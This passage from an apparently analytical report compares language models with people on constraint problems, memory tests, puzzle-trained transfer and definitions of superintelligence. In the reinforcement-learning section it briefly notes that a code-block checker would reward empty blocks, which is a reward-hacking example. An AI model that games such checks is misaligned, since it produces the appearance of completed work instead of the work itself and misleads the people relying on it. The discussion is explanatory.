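Oh and Linzen, who write about reading rather than problem-solving, mention an effect that could matter for constraints, but they call the evidence preliminary. Readers struggle to work out who ate what in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", apparently because their memories of the three animals interfere with one another. The probabilities that models assign to the words show much less of this difficulty, but predicting the next word may be easier than understanding the sentence. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) found that models' accuracy fell steadily as sentences became more deeply nested. On sentences with plausible meanings, people's accuracy fell from 83% with one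 level of nesting to 39% with three, then rose to 72% with four, perhaps because they began to pay closer attention to the grammar.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave models a set of standard psychological tests. The table shows the range of accuracy for models without long reasoning, next to typical human scores from earlier research.

| Task | Models | People |
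|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | about 0% (usual limit: 7 digits) |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | about 0% (usual limit: 5 digits) |
| Remember items while checking sums | 92–99% | about 53% |
| Say whether an item matches the one three places back | 67–85% | about 75% |
| Respond to the middle letter when its neighbours call for a different response | about 40–60% | 93–96% |
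| Sort cards by a hidden rule that changes | 12–52% | 77% |

The digit results exaggerate the models' advantage. A person hears or sees each digit once, while the model has the whole list in its prompt. Anyone with the list on paper could copy 50 digits. They could also reverse 15, which some of the models could not do. The tests therefore show that models are excellent at retrieving text from the prompt but less reliable at manipulating it.

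In the card-sorting test, participants must work out whether to sort by number, colour or shape. They learn only whether each choice was right, and the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Models did badly even when the prompt listed the possible rules and described a good strategy. A similar weakness could affect a model revising a duty roster repeatedly as people call in sick.

Long reasoning fixed only the problem with conflicting letters, where it raised accuracy from 47% to 91% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 64% to 98.5% for a larger Qwen model. On card sorting, the best reasoning model reached 53%, and the reasoning often hit a 30,000-token limit before producing an answer. All the models were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so frontier models may not share these weaknesses.

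Two other studies suggest that errors in people and models have a similar cause. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words. They made more errors on longer lists, but they nearly always confused the correct word with another on the same list, so they remembered the words but lost track of which went where. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, examined the internal workings of 15 models as they matched an item to one several places back. When a model missed a match, its attention had usually gone to the right item, but information from competing items had corrupted the answer.

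If the same applies to constraint problems, people and models should be more likely to give a nurse the wrong shift than to schedule a nurse who does not exist. But in the business problems described earlier, models' most common mistake in bin packing was to name a bin that did not exist.

A model can lose track of competing items even in a short text. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) describes a point beyond which recall collapses when a model has to remember which value belongs to which name. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it had to track two values, but less than 5% of the time with 46, in texts of the same length.

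Doing two things at once also causes errors. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that three models followed formatting instructions 2% to 21% less often when they also had a substantive task, such as a school mathematics problem. They were most likely to miss instructions about how to end the text. Formatting instructions also reduced accuracy on the task itself, in one case from 93% to 27% on the mathematics problems.

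A reasoning model's written chain of steps works much like a person's notes. It replaces one step that relates many things with several steps that each relate a few. Models can write such notes far faster than people can, but each step can introduce an error.

### Why checkable problems suit reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and it is the usual way to turn a language model into a reasoning model. For a constraint problem, the model first makes several attempts at the same problem. A program then checks each answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 if not. Finally, the training procedure adjusts the network so that the words in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. One common method, in simplified form, sets the size of the adjustment by

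learning signal = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the problem

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then has a signal of 0.75 and each failure a signal of −0.25. If all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Training problems have to be neither too hard nor too easy for the current model. This is easy to arrange with constraint problems, because a program can generate any number of them at any size. For a logic grid, the program can choose a solution, then add clues that are true of it until no other solution fits. As the model improves, the program can make the grids larger. No person has to grade the answers, so a model can practise on far more puzzles than anyone could solve in a lifetime.

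Diagnosis is much harder to use for training, because it may take months to establish what was wrong with a patient, and experts may still disagree. Optimisation is somewhere in between. A program can easily check which of two feasible schedules is shorter, so training can reward improvement, but proving that a schedule is optimal takes much more computation.

A checking program also tests only the rules that someone has written into it. In the instruction tests described earlier, most answers that passed a check for code blocks contained empty ones. Using such a check as a training reward would encourage more empty blocks.

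The problems that models practise on may help explain why their abilities are so uneven. de Langis and colleagues note that reasoning models learned phrases such as "let me double check" on problems very different from the psychological tests, where these habits hurt their performance. In the card-sorting test, one model doubted a rule immediately after being told that its choice was correct. Checking again makes sense when a long proof may contain a mistake, but here the feedback had already settled the question.

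### Comparing the cases

The table collects the main cases from the earlier sections. In the fourth column, "one solution" means the problem had a single correct answer, so a solver did not have to compare feasible solutions.

| Problem | Compared with | Who did better | Optimal answer required? | Did familiar wording or more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Blocksworld tasks | 50 people | Model | No | Familiar names helped a lot |
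| Large planning tasks | Conventional planners | Roughly level | No | Familiar names helped a little |
| Business problems, no tools | Solver | Solver | Yes | Not tested |
| Large job-shop problems, solved by model-written code | Commercial solvers and published records | Model | No, but shorter was better | Not tested |
| 2026 AtCoder heuristic final | 12 expert programmers | Model | No, the highest score won | Not tested |
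| Sudoku with new rules | No measured human score | Probably top human solvers | One solution | Not tested |
| *Times* crossword final | Human finalists | Model, mainly on speed | One solution | Vocabulary and typical clues probably helped |
| Spelling Bee | 10,000 players per puzzle | Probably people, against small models | No, more words were better | Not tested |
| Long lists of writing instructions | No one | Unknown | No | Not tested |
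| Enigma message | Specialists' earlier attempts | Model | One solution | A related message helped |
| Emergency-department diagnosis | Two experienced doctors | Model | One solution | More data helped the doctors more |

Models did better on optimisation when they could write and run programs than when they had to produce the answer directly. Without tools, the models usually missed the optimum on the business problems, while agents with tools came very close to a proven bound on a large job-shop problem. Models can therefore find good solutions as well as feasible ones. But the agents were newer models and had hours to work, so tools may not account for all of the difference.

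Access to tools doesn't explain every result. Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the best planner without using tools, and a commercial solver outperformed the agents' programs on one group of job-shop problems with transport robots.

None of the models' wins over people clearly came from holding more constraints in mind. People's failures at Blocksworld were probably mostly slips, the AI systems in AtCoder contests could make far more attempts, and the models' advantage in the crossword was mostly speed. Much of their lead in diagnosis probably came from broad medical knowledge. In each case people had the problem in front of them, so a small working memory would have slowed them down, but they could still look back at every constraint.

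A version of Halford's experiment could test whether models do better because they have better access to the problem. Researchers would give people and models problems of the same length, but vary how many things have to be related at once. Some people would have paper and plenty of time, and others would have neither. If the explanation is right, the models' lead should grow with the number of related things when people have neither, and shrink when people have both.

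Familiar wording helped models in both planning tests, but it may help people too. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) gave people and models the same problems about relations, in ordinary English and in abstract terms. In one version of the task, people were right 88% to 91% of the time with English wording and 50% to 56% with abstract wording, while GPT-4.1 made no errors with either. In another version, the wording made little difference to people, while GPT-4.1 did somewhat worse with abstract terms. The human percentages are rough, since they seem to come from only about 32 answers per condition, but they support the objection that disguised planning tasks need a human baseline.

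The effect of more data seems to depend on whether it adds to what the model already knows or replaces it. A short note about a patient leaves a lot to background knowledge, which favours a model trained on most of the medical literature. A full record gives everyone many of the missing facts, which may be why the doctors narrowed the gap. With the Enigma message, the specialists already had the useful extra text, and the model's advantage came from proposing to use it and testing the idea. If this is right, models should have their largest lead over people when the prompt is short and the relevant background is wide. This is almost the reverse of the claim that they excel when given a great deal of data.

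## Whether skill with constraints carries over to other tasks

When a model clearly beats people at a constraint problem, the result shows only that it is better at that problem. A person's score on a reasoning test is a fair guide to many of their other abilities. Reading a model's score the same way would require evidence that the skill transfers, meaning that learning one kind of task improves performance on another, or at least that the abilities are correlated in models as they are in people.

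### Why one test predicts others in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every collection of mental tests. Tests that require combining several rules are among the best predictors of performance on other tests. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing. One rule may govern the shapes in each row, another their number and a third their shading, and only one of the answer choices obeys all three. Each puzzle is a small constraint problem, yet scores on the test correlate with vocabulary, school grades and performance at work.

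Psychologists summarise such correlations with a common factor, the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, then

share of the differences captured = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, their first principal component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%, of the variance in people's scores. More than half of the variance is then specific to individual tests, so even in people, a score on one test only loosely predicts a score on another.

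Psychologists still disagree about what causes this correlation. Some point to a shared resource such as working memory, and others to skills that help one another develop during childhood. On either account, the correlation depends on people having similar brains and broadly similar upbringings. It describes differences within one population and can disappear in another. For example, a child who is good at working out meanings from context picks up more words, which makes vocabulary a reasonable sign of reasoning ability. Almost every word appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model's vocabulary is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

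*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests but could do nothing else, so its scores were not evidence of general intelligence. The program was part of an undergraduate project. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it covered a few common types of question. Given the series 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, it could try standard patterns until it found that the gaps double, which makes the next number 65. For types of question that the program could not attempt, the researchers gave it the score expected from guessing.

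A language model is different because the same system also translates, writes essays and explains tax rules, though nobody programmed those tasks separately. But evidence of that breadth has to come from tests of those other tasks, since an IQ or Sudoku score can't establish it.

### Common factors across language models

Models' scores on different tests correlate. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong common factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) fitted the data better than one.

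A common factor among models may arise because some are larger and trained more than others. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on it. Height and vocabulary also correlate among pupils in a school because both increase with age, but growing taller doesn't teach anyone words. The correlation between models therefore leaves open whether making one model better at constraint problems would make it better at anything else.

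Even planning may involve several separate abilities. In a July 2026 study, Huang and colleagues gave eleven open models 1,040 questions of eight kinds. The models answered directly, with written reasoning, or as agents that kept notes in files. The researchers then asked how many underlying abilities would best explain which questions each model got right.

Two abilities fitted best. The first, which they call operational reasoning, is working out what an action requires and what it changes. In the example of the truck that takes a package from Paris to London, it is enough to tell whether the driver can unload now. The second, structural enumeration, concerns everything that could happen from a given state. It covers questions such as whether any sequence of actions gets the package to London, and what must be true at some point in every such sequence. In their model the abilities multiply:

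probability of a correct answer = chance of managing the operational part × chance of managing the enumeration part

A model with a 90% chance of success on the first ability and a 20% chance on the second would answer correctly only 18% of the time, and improving the first could not raise this above 20%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. This fits the results from the planning competition domains, where models did well on repetitive tasks and badly on Sokoban.

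The evidence for two abilities is limited, though. One ability alone predicted 84.7% of held-out answers correctly, and adding the second raised this only to 86.1%. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, so frontier models may have improved at both.

Another experiment helps show what the weaker ability consists of. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.9% on questions about whether a state is reachable, and 70.0% when its prompt included a correct list of the reachable states. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35.4%, mostly because it translated the problem wrongly. The final answer was correct whenever the program's list was correct.

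### Training on puzzles, testing on mathematics

The most direct way to test for transfer is to train a model on constraint puzzles and see whether it improves at other tasks. Mathematics is the usual choice because it also involves trying steps, checking them and backtracking when they fail.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, each with three to seven people. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. If Ann says that she and Bob are both knaves, for example, she must be a knave, because a knight could not say so. Her statement is therefore false, so Bob is a knight. After training, the model's average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight people, more than it had seen in training, its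 accuracy rose from 1% to 67%.

The model also improved by 125% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, and by 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, and the starting score on AIME was probably low. A much larger Qwen2.5 model scored 16.6% on the 2024 contest before any such training. If the smaller model began at 4%, a 125% gain would take it to 9%.

Some or all of the gain may also come from memorisation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave a Qwen2.5 model closely related to the one trained on knights and knaves the first 60% of published contest problems. It completed the rest word for word for 34% of the AMC problems and 13% of those from AIME 2024, but for none from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. A Llama model of similar size completed none. Training on puzzles cannot have taught the model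 the contest problems, but it may have made the model better at recalling answers it had already memorised. Wu and colleagues found that even random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a maths test it had partly memorised. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only rewards for correct answers produced steady improvement. They did not test the model trained on knights and knaves, so its gain may still partly or wholly reflect better reasoning.

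*Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on an equal mixture of mathematics and puzzles of 36 types, including Sudoku, logic grids and route-finding. During reinforcement learning, the model's score on these types of puzzle rose from 46.6% to 62.6%, and its score on a separate collection of rule-based puzzles rose from 61.0% to 65.0%. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 62.0% to 60.6% even though half of the training was mathematics, so the puzzles evidently did not help with mathematics.

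The same researchers then added 20,000 puzzles to the training of a far larger model, Seed1.5-Thinking. Its scores rose by 0.8 points on AIME 2024, 1.9 on AIME 2025, 0.4 on a harder maths test and 0.8 on a test of graduate-level science. They call this almost a free lunch, but the gains are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 1.9 points is little more than half a problem. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* later reports that training on more varied puzzles, which AI agents developed from existing ones, gave a score on the same contest 3.0 points higher than training on the originals, or about one problem.

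The best evidence for transfer comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They object that the 36-puzzle study mixed mathematics into the training, and that the knights-and-knaves study did not show whether the model could solve problems that had been out of its reach. Their own training used only four types of grid puzzle. The model was OLMo3-7B, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found no sign of memorised test problems in an earlier OLMo model. They counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right, on a set of 100 olympiad-level problems:

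| Stage of training | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16 |
| After imitating DeepSeek's correct puzzle solutions | 23 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29 |
| After the same reinforcement learning with an added reward for unusual correct solutions | 36 |

The researchers also sorted the steps in the model's written reasoning by type. Before training, the model hardly ever proposed tentative ideas or backtracked on maths problems. After it was trained to imitate the puzzle solutions, it did both. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced longer runs of calculating and checking, but cut tentative proposals by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The reward for unusual solutions brought these habits back, as intended.

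An increase from 16 to 36 is too large to attribute to chance, although the separate steps of six or seven problems are less certain. It is less clear how much of the increase came from the puzzles. DeepSeek's model had also learned mathematics, so imitating it may have taught a general style of reasoning that solutions on another subject would have taught equally well. The experiment had no comparison group trained on such solutions.

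In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of training. They trained a small Qwen3 model on 5,000 problems from one of four fields at a time and tested it on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Knights and knaves | 36 types of puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
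| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| 36 types of puzzle | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

In the third row, practice at knights and knaves raised the score on other puzzles by 3.4 points and on mathematics by 24.2. This is odd, because a general skill of fitting constraints together should have helped most with other puzzles. Training on science questions raised the mathematics score almost as much, and training on varied puzzles raised it less. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics before the experiment, so almost any training helped it use what it had learned, whereas puzzles were unfamiliar and had to be practised directly. That seems right to me, and it means that a rise in maths scores is poor evidence that constraint skill has transferred. Some of the rise may also come from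 memory, since *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found signs that a larger Qwen3 model had memorised maths problems.

Other results are mixed. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), training on six of seven puzzle types raised the average maths score 0.4 to 2.3 points from a baseline of 44.5%, while training on the seventh, logic grids, lowered it 0.6 points. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained image-processing models on jigsaws, missing patches and rotated pictures. Training on one type improved performance on that type but worsened it on the others. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on mathematics alone improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% and worsened it on coding by 3.23%. Whether training on one task helps or harms performance on another seems to depend on the model and the tests.

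Skill at formulating problems for a solver could plausibly transfer more widely. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, train models to do this, with one reward for the right answer and another if the model's formula is logically equivalent to the correct one. In one example, the task is to count the ways a factory can pack exactly 50 items in boxes of four and six. The formula is 4x + 6y = 50, where x and y are the numbers of each kind of box and can't be negative, and the solver finds four solutions. Sun and Meel report substantial gains on both the type of puzzle used in training and other types. A model that has learned to write down constraints can leave the search to software that works on any of them, so it has less to relearn when the puzzle changes.

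### Chollet's objection to measuring skill

All of these experiments measure how well a model does after practice. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knows. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at Sudoku, one after 20 puzzles and the other after a million. By this definition, the first is more intelligent.

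Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are an attempt to put this into practice. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chen and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on public examples from both versions. Its score on the first rose from 6.0% to 32.8%, ahead of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reached only 0.6% on the harder second version. Chollet's argument would lead us to expect this kind of result, in which training produces a good score on one test but barely helps on its successor.

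The third version is interactive. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan. Finding the rules is most of the work in these games, whereas nearly all the constraint problems discussed so far give the solver the rules to satisfy.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games refers to what people achieve collectively, not to their average score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 participants and 135 games. According to the selection rules that brianpeiris quotes in an online discussion, ten people attempted each game, and it qualified if at least two of them independently completed every level. Many games had six or more successful players. A typical participant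 therefore probably failed a substantial share of the games.

The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in spring 2026, but those scores are now out of date. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compared the number of actions the model took with a human baseline on each level it completed. Once GPT-6 Astra had learned how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people and often needed fewer actions than the baseline.

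This comparison leaves out the levels that the model never finished, presumably those whose rules it failed to discover. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat what they have practised. ARC Prize treats the number of actions as a measure of how efficiently a player turns information into a strategy. But this measure doesn't account for earlier experience, and a model may have trained on thousands of similar games, while a person may have played video games since childhood. Chollet's definition requires an allowance for such prior knowledge, and nobody has a good way to calculate it for a system trained on much of the internet.

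### Sotala's argument from surprising failures

A related argument starts from tasks that models ought to find easy. Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI*, collected cases in which capable models broke simple instructions, lost repeatedly at noughts and crosses in the same way, or forgot that a character in a story had left an object in another room. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence.)

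One of the cases is a constraint problem. Six pieces lie on a three-by-three board with three empty squares, and the task is to move them into a new arrangement in as few moves as possible:

| Start | | | Target | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Leaf | – | Snake | Star | Flower |
| Bell | Snake | Star | – | Sun | – |
| – | Flower | – | Leaf | – | Bell |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an illegal move and lost track of pieces, although it had "double-checked" its answer several times. Four other models moved pieces diagonally. GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves, but it is 15. But when Sotala first asked Claude how such puzzles could be solved in general, it named a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

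Sotala concluded that the models were matching each problem to a familiar template instead of analyzing the problem itself. He wrote that extra training could easily fix any of these failures, so later success on the same tasks would be no evidence of general intelligence. He was worried because all the training so far had not been enough for tasks that many schoolchildren can do.

Later models solved the puzzle. On the day OpenAI released o4-mini, one reader reported that it had found a valid solution in 15 moves, and others said the same of o1 and o3, which wrote and ran a search program. Another reader pointed out a pattern in which someone names a task as proof that language models can't reach general intelligence, and the next models succeed at it within months. That reader's own list of the strongest challenges had lasted four months.

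Taken alone, this reply doesn't address Sotala's point, because he had predicted that the particular failures would go away. But his rule that successes don't count as evidence makes the argument hard to test. A fairer test would compare how often successive models fail at simple, unpublished tasks. Sotala changed his mind about part of the argument for a different reason. At first he was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. His confidence fell to 30% at most after he considered that a model could learn general habits, such as checking its writing for contradictions, which might catch many kinds of error.

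A short argument missing from o4-mini's answer shows that the puzzle can't be solved in fewer than 15 moves. Counting rows and columns, Sun, Snake and Star are each two steps from their targets, and Leaf, Bell and Flower are each three steps away. The total is 15, and each move can reduce it by only one. The model's justification was that an exhaustive search had found nothing shorter. That is correct, but the same difference appears in the Sudoku variants, where experts find a short argument and software searches. Few people who could solve this puzzle by hand would have seen the argument either. People who replied to Sotala also noted that humans often fail to apply what they learned from one puzzle to another with the same structure but different names.

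### Breadth in mathematics, unevenness in research

Recent mathematical results are a much harder test of breadth than contest problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

A counterexample disproves a conjecture by meeting all its conditions but not its conclusion. Finding one is often a constraint satisfaction problem with an enormous search space. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Most of the AI results therefore required something else, usually a proof. If AI's strength were mainly in searching for counterexamples, they should have made up an unusually large share of its results.

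Language models' success in mathematics shows that they are broad, but it doesn't show that skill at one kind of problem produced skill at the others. Mathematics, like constraint problems, is good for training because a program or an expert can check the answer, and models have trained heavily on it. A sceptic could also object that a proof is itself a constraint problem, since every step must follow from earlier ones. This objection is weaker, because if constraint satisfaction includes nearly all of mathematics, skill at it is already very general.

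Much of OpenAI's own research is less tidy than constraint problems. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

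Some of this spread may come from how hard the tasks were or which ones researchers chose to hand over, and a person's success would also vary between the two jobs. But both jobs are technical work in the same company, and they have much more in common with each other than with Sudoku or nurse scheduling. If success on one is such a poor guide to success on the other, a high score on constraint puzzles can't be a reliable guide to either.

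## Whether this strength justifies the word superintelligence

A high score on constraint problems is weak evidence of a model's other abilities, but today's models have shown many of those abilities separately. Some people think all these abilities together already amount to superintelligence. Others accept nearly all the same results but reject the word, often because they define it differently.

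### What the word usually means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish the term. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, and gave reasons to expect one in the first third of this century. On the website Edge, he wrote that it must vastly outperform those brains in every significant cognitive domain. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a slightly weaker definition from his 2014 book, which requires the system to greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". It also quotes Alan Turing's colleague I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good expected such a machine to design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual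 activity.

All these definitions require breadth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in a single domain. A system whose only great strength was satisfying many constraints at once wouldn't qualify either.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 that rates performance and generality separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for general systems. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues rated systems from about 2024 as "Emerging", one step below Competent. The scale uses the same levels for narrow systems. A table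 in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI, and marks superintelligence as not yet achieved.

By this scale, OpenAI's system was superhuman at the problem in the 2026 AtCoder heuristic final, and Darmok was superhuman at the *Times* crossword. But "narrow" doesn't fit GPT-6 Astra well, since it solves crosswords, breaks ciphers and plays unfamiliar games. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the scale has only two levels of generality. They propose five, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Five levels describe current models better, though someone still has to decide what counts as one kind of task.

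### Human-level reasoning with a computer's memory

The economist Noah Smith argues in a 2026 essay, which Asia Times reprinted, that superintelligence is already here. A century ago, he writes, people would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence. Once computers far surpassed us at both, we reserved the word for what machines still couldn't do, such as using language and recognising complicated patterns. Language models now do those things about as well as people. Because they also have a computer's speed and memory, they can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, be expert in every subject at once and work without rest, which no person can do.

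One of Smith's examples resembles the optimisation problems in this report. GPT-5 chose experiments, an automated laboratory ran them and returned the results, and the cost of producing a protein fell by 40%. A commentator Smith quotes estimated that a researcher might test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, while the system tested 6,000 in each round. At the human rate, one round would take 17 to 25 years. Some of the credit belongs to the laboratory's robots, but a system that can use thousands of results per round gains far more from them than a person would.

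Smith agrees that AI is still worse than people at some things, but he argues that human abilities are uneven too. He says chimpanzees have better working memory than people and rabbits have better hearing, yet nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

A reader of Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, objected that "superintelligence" already has a fairly specific meaning. The reader defined general intelligence as the flexibility to use any kind of information for any kind of goal, and superintelligence as a more powerful version of that. On this view, people don't usually mean a system that is well below human level at many common-sense tasks. This is the best objection to Smith's essay because it applies even if AI systems have all the abilities he lists. His comparison with animals doesn't fully answer it, because it shows only that a general intelligence can have weaknesses,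 and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows hardly any.

Smith could appeal to another of Bostrom's categories, speed superintelligence, which Pablo's forum entry *Speed superintelligence* summarises as a system that can do what an ordinary human mind can, but far faster. This suits Smith's argument because the system doesn't have to reason better than a person. It must still match the breadth of a human mind, though, so the essay's claim depends on how much a typical person can do that the models cannot.

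Extra speed also helps more on some tasks than on others. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel might be only a little quicker than one.

Constraint problems are unusually good at turning speed into quality. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

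1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

If a program can check the answers, the model has in effect solved the puzzle. Without a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, the user has 500 answers, of which about five are right. Real attempts are not independent, as the tests of long instruction lists showed, but being able to check the answers still makes this difference. A model that is superhuman at timetables because it can make thousands of attempts may have no such advantage in deciding whom to hire.

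Smith suggests a further reason to abandon Bostrom's definition, which is that people may already be close to the best possible performance at some tasks, such as recommending a film. In a later essay on Noahpinion, he quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect that AI will not forecast elections much better than trained people because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. He also quotes François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement eventually matters less. If many domains have such limits, no system could greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, so superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be impossible. That would be a reason to use another word for very powerful systems, but it would not show that today's systems meet Bostrom's definition.

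### General intelligence without perfection

Others make the more modest claim that AI has reached human-level general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models have it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar argument in their 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers far surpassed it.

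The *Nature* article uses a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. As Erika Johnson explains in a piece for the University of California, the article drops requirements that no individual person meets. A general intelligence needn't be free of errors, master every subject or work the way a human brain does. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They held that the best models had reached the first two. Since the wave of mathematical proofs later in 2026, the evidence for the third has become much stronger, at least in mathematics.

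In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour cannot define intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could in principle give every right answer and nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that we normally judge people by what they do, but thinks we should also consider how a machine came to behave as it does, just as someone who knows that a shop sells convincing imitation fruit should stop trusting a quick look.

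Constraint problems help answer one version of this objection. A 3-SAT formula with 20 variables and 85 clauses draws on 9,120 possible clauses, because three variables can be chosen from 20 in 1,140 ways and each set of three allows eight clauses. That makes about 10^208 possible formulas, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A model that reliably solves new random formulas of this size must therefore be working out the answers, since no machine could store them all. Maudlin's point, however, is about the concept, and he regards language models as proof that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being impossibly large. Test scores can't settle that disagreement, because both sides accept them.

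A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* complained that Chen and colleagues set a low standard when it suits them. They don't expect a model to equal the best specialists in every science, because no single person could. But a model has memory, data and computing power that no person has, and the commenter would expect a human with those resources to do at least as well as the specialists. This demand is reasonable for judging how well a system uses its resources, but it matters less for judging what the system can do, which is what the article's definition covers.

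Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that the article defines general intelligence by human tasks but later dismisses the demand for physical skills as a bias in favour of humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar slip from "general intelligence" to the established term "artificial general intelligence".

Even if every objection failed, the article wouldn't support the claim about superintelligence. Chen warns that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. The article's argument relies on lowering expectations to what individual people can do, and superintelligence requires far more than that.

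### Why one task can't settle the question

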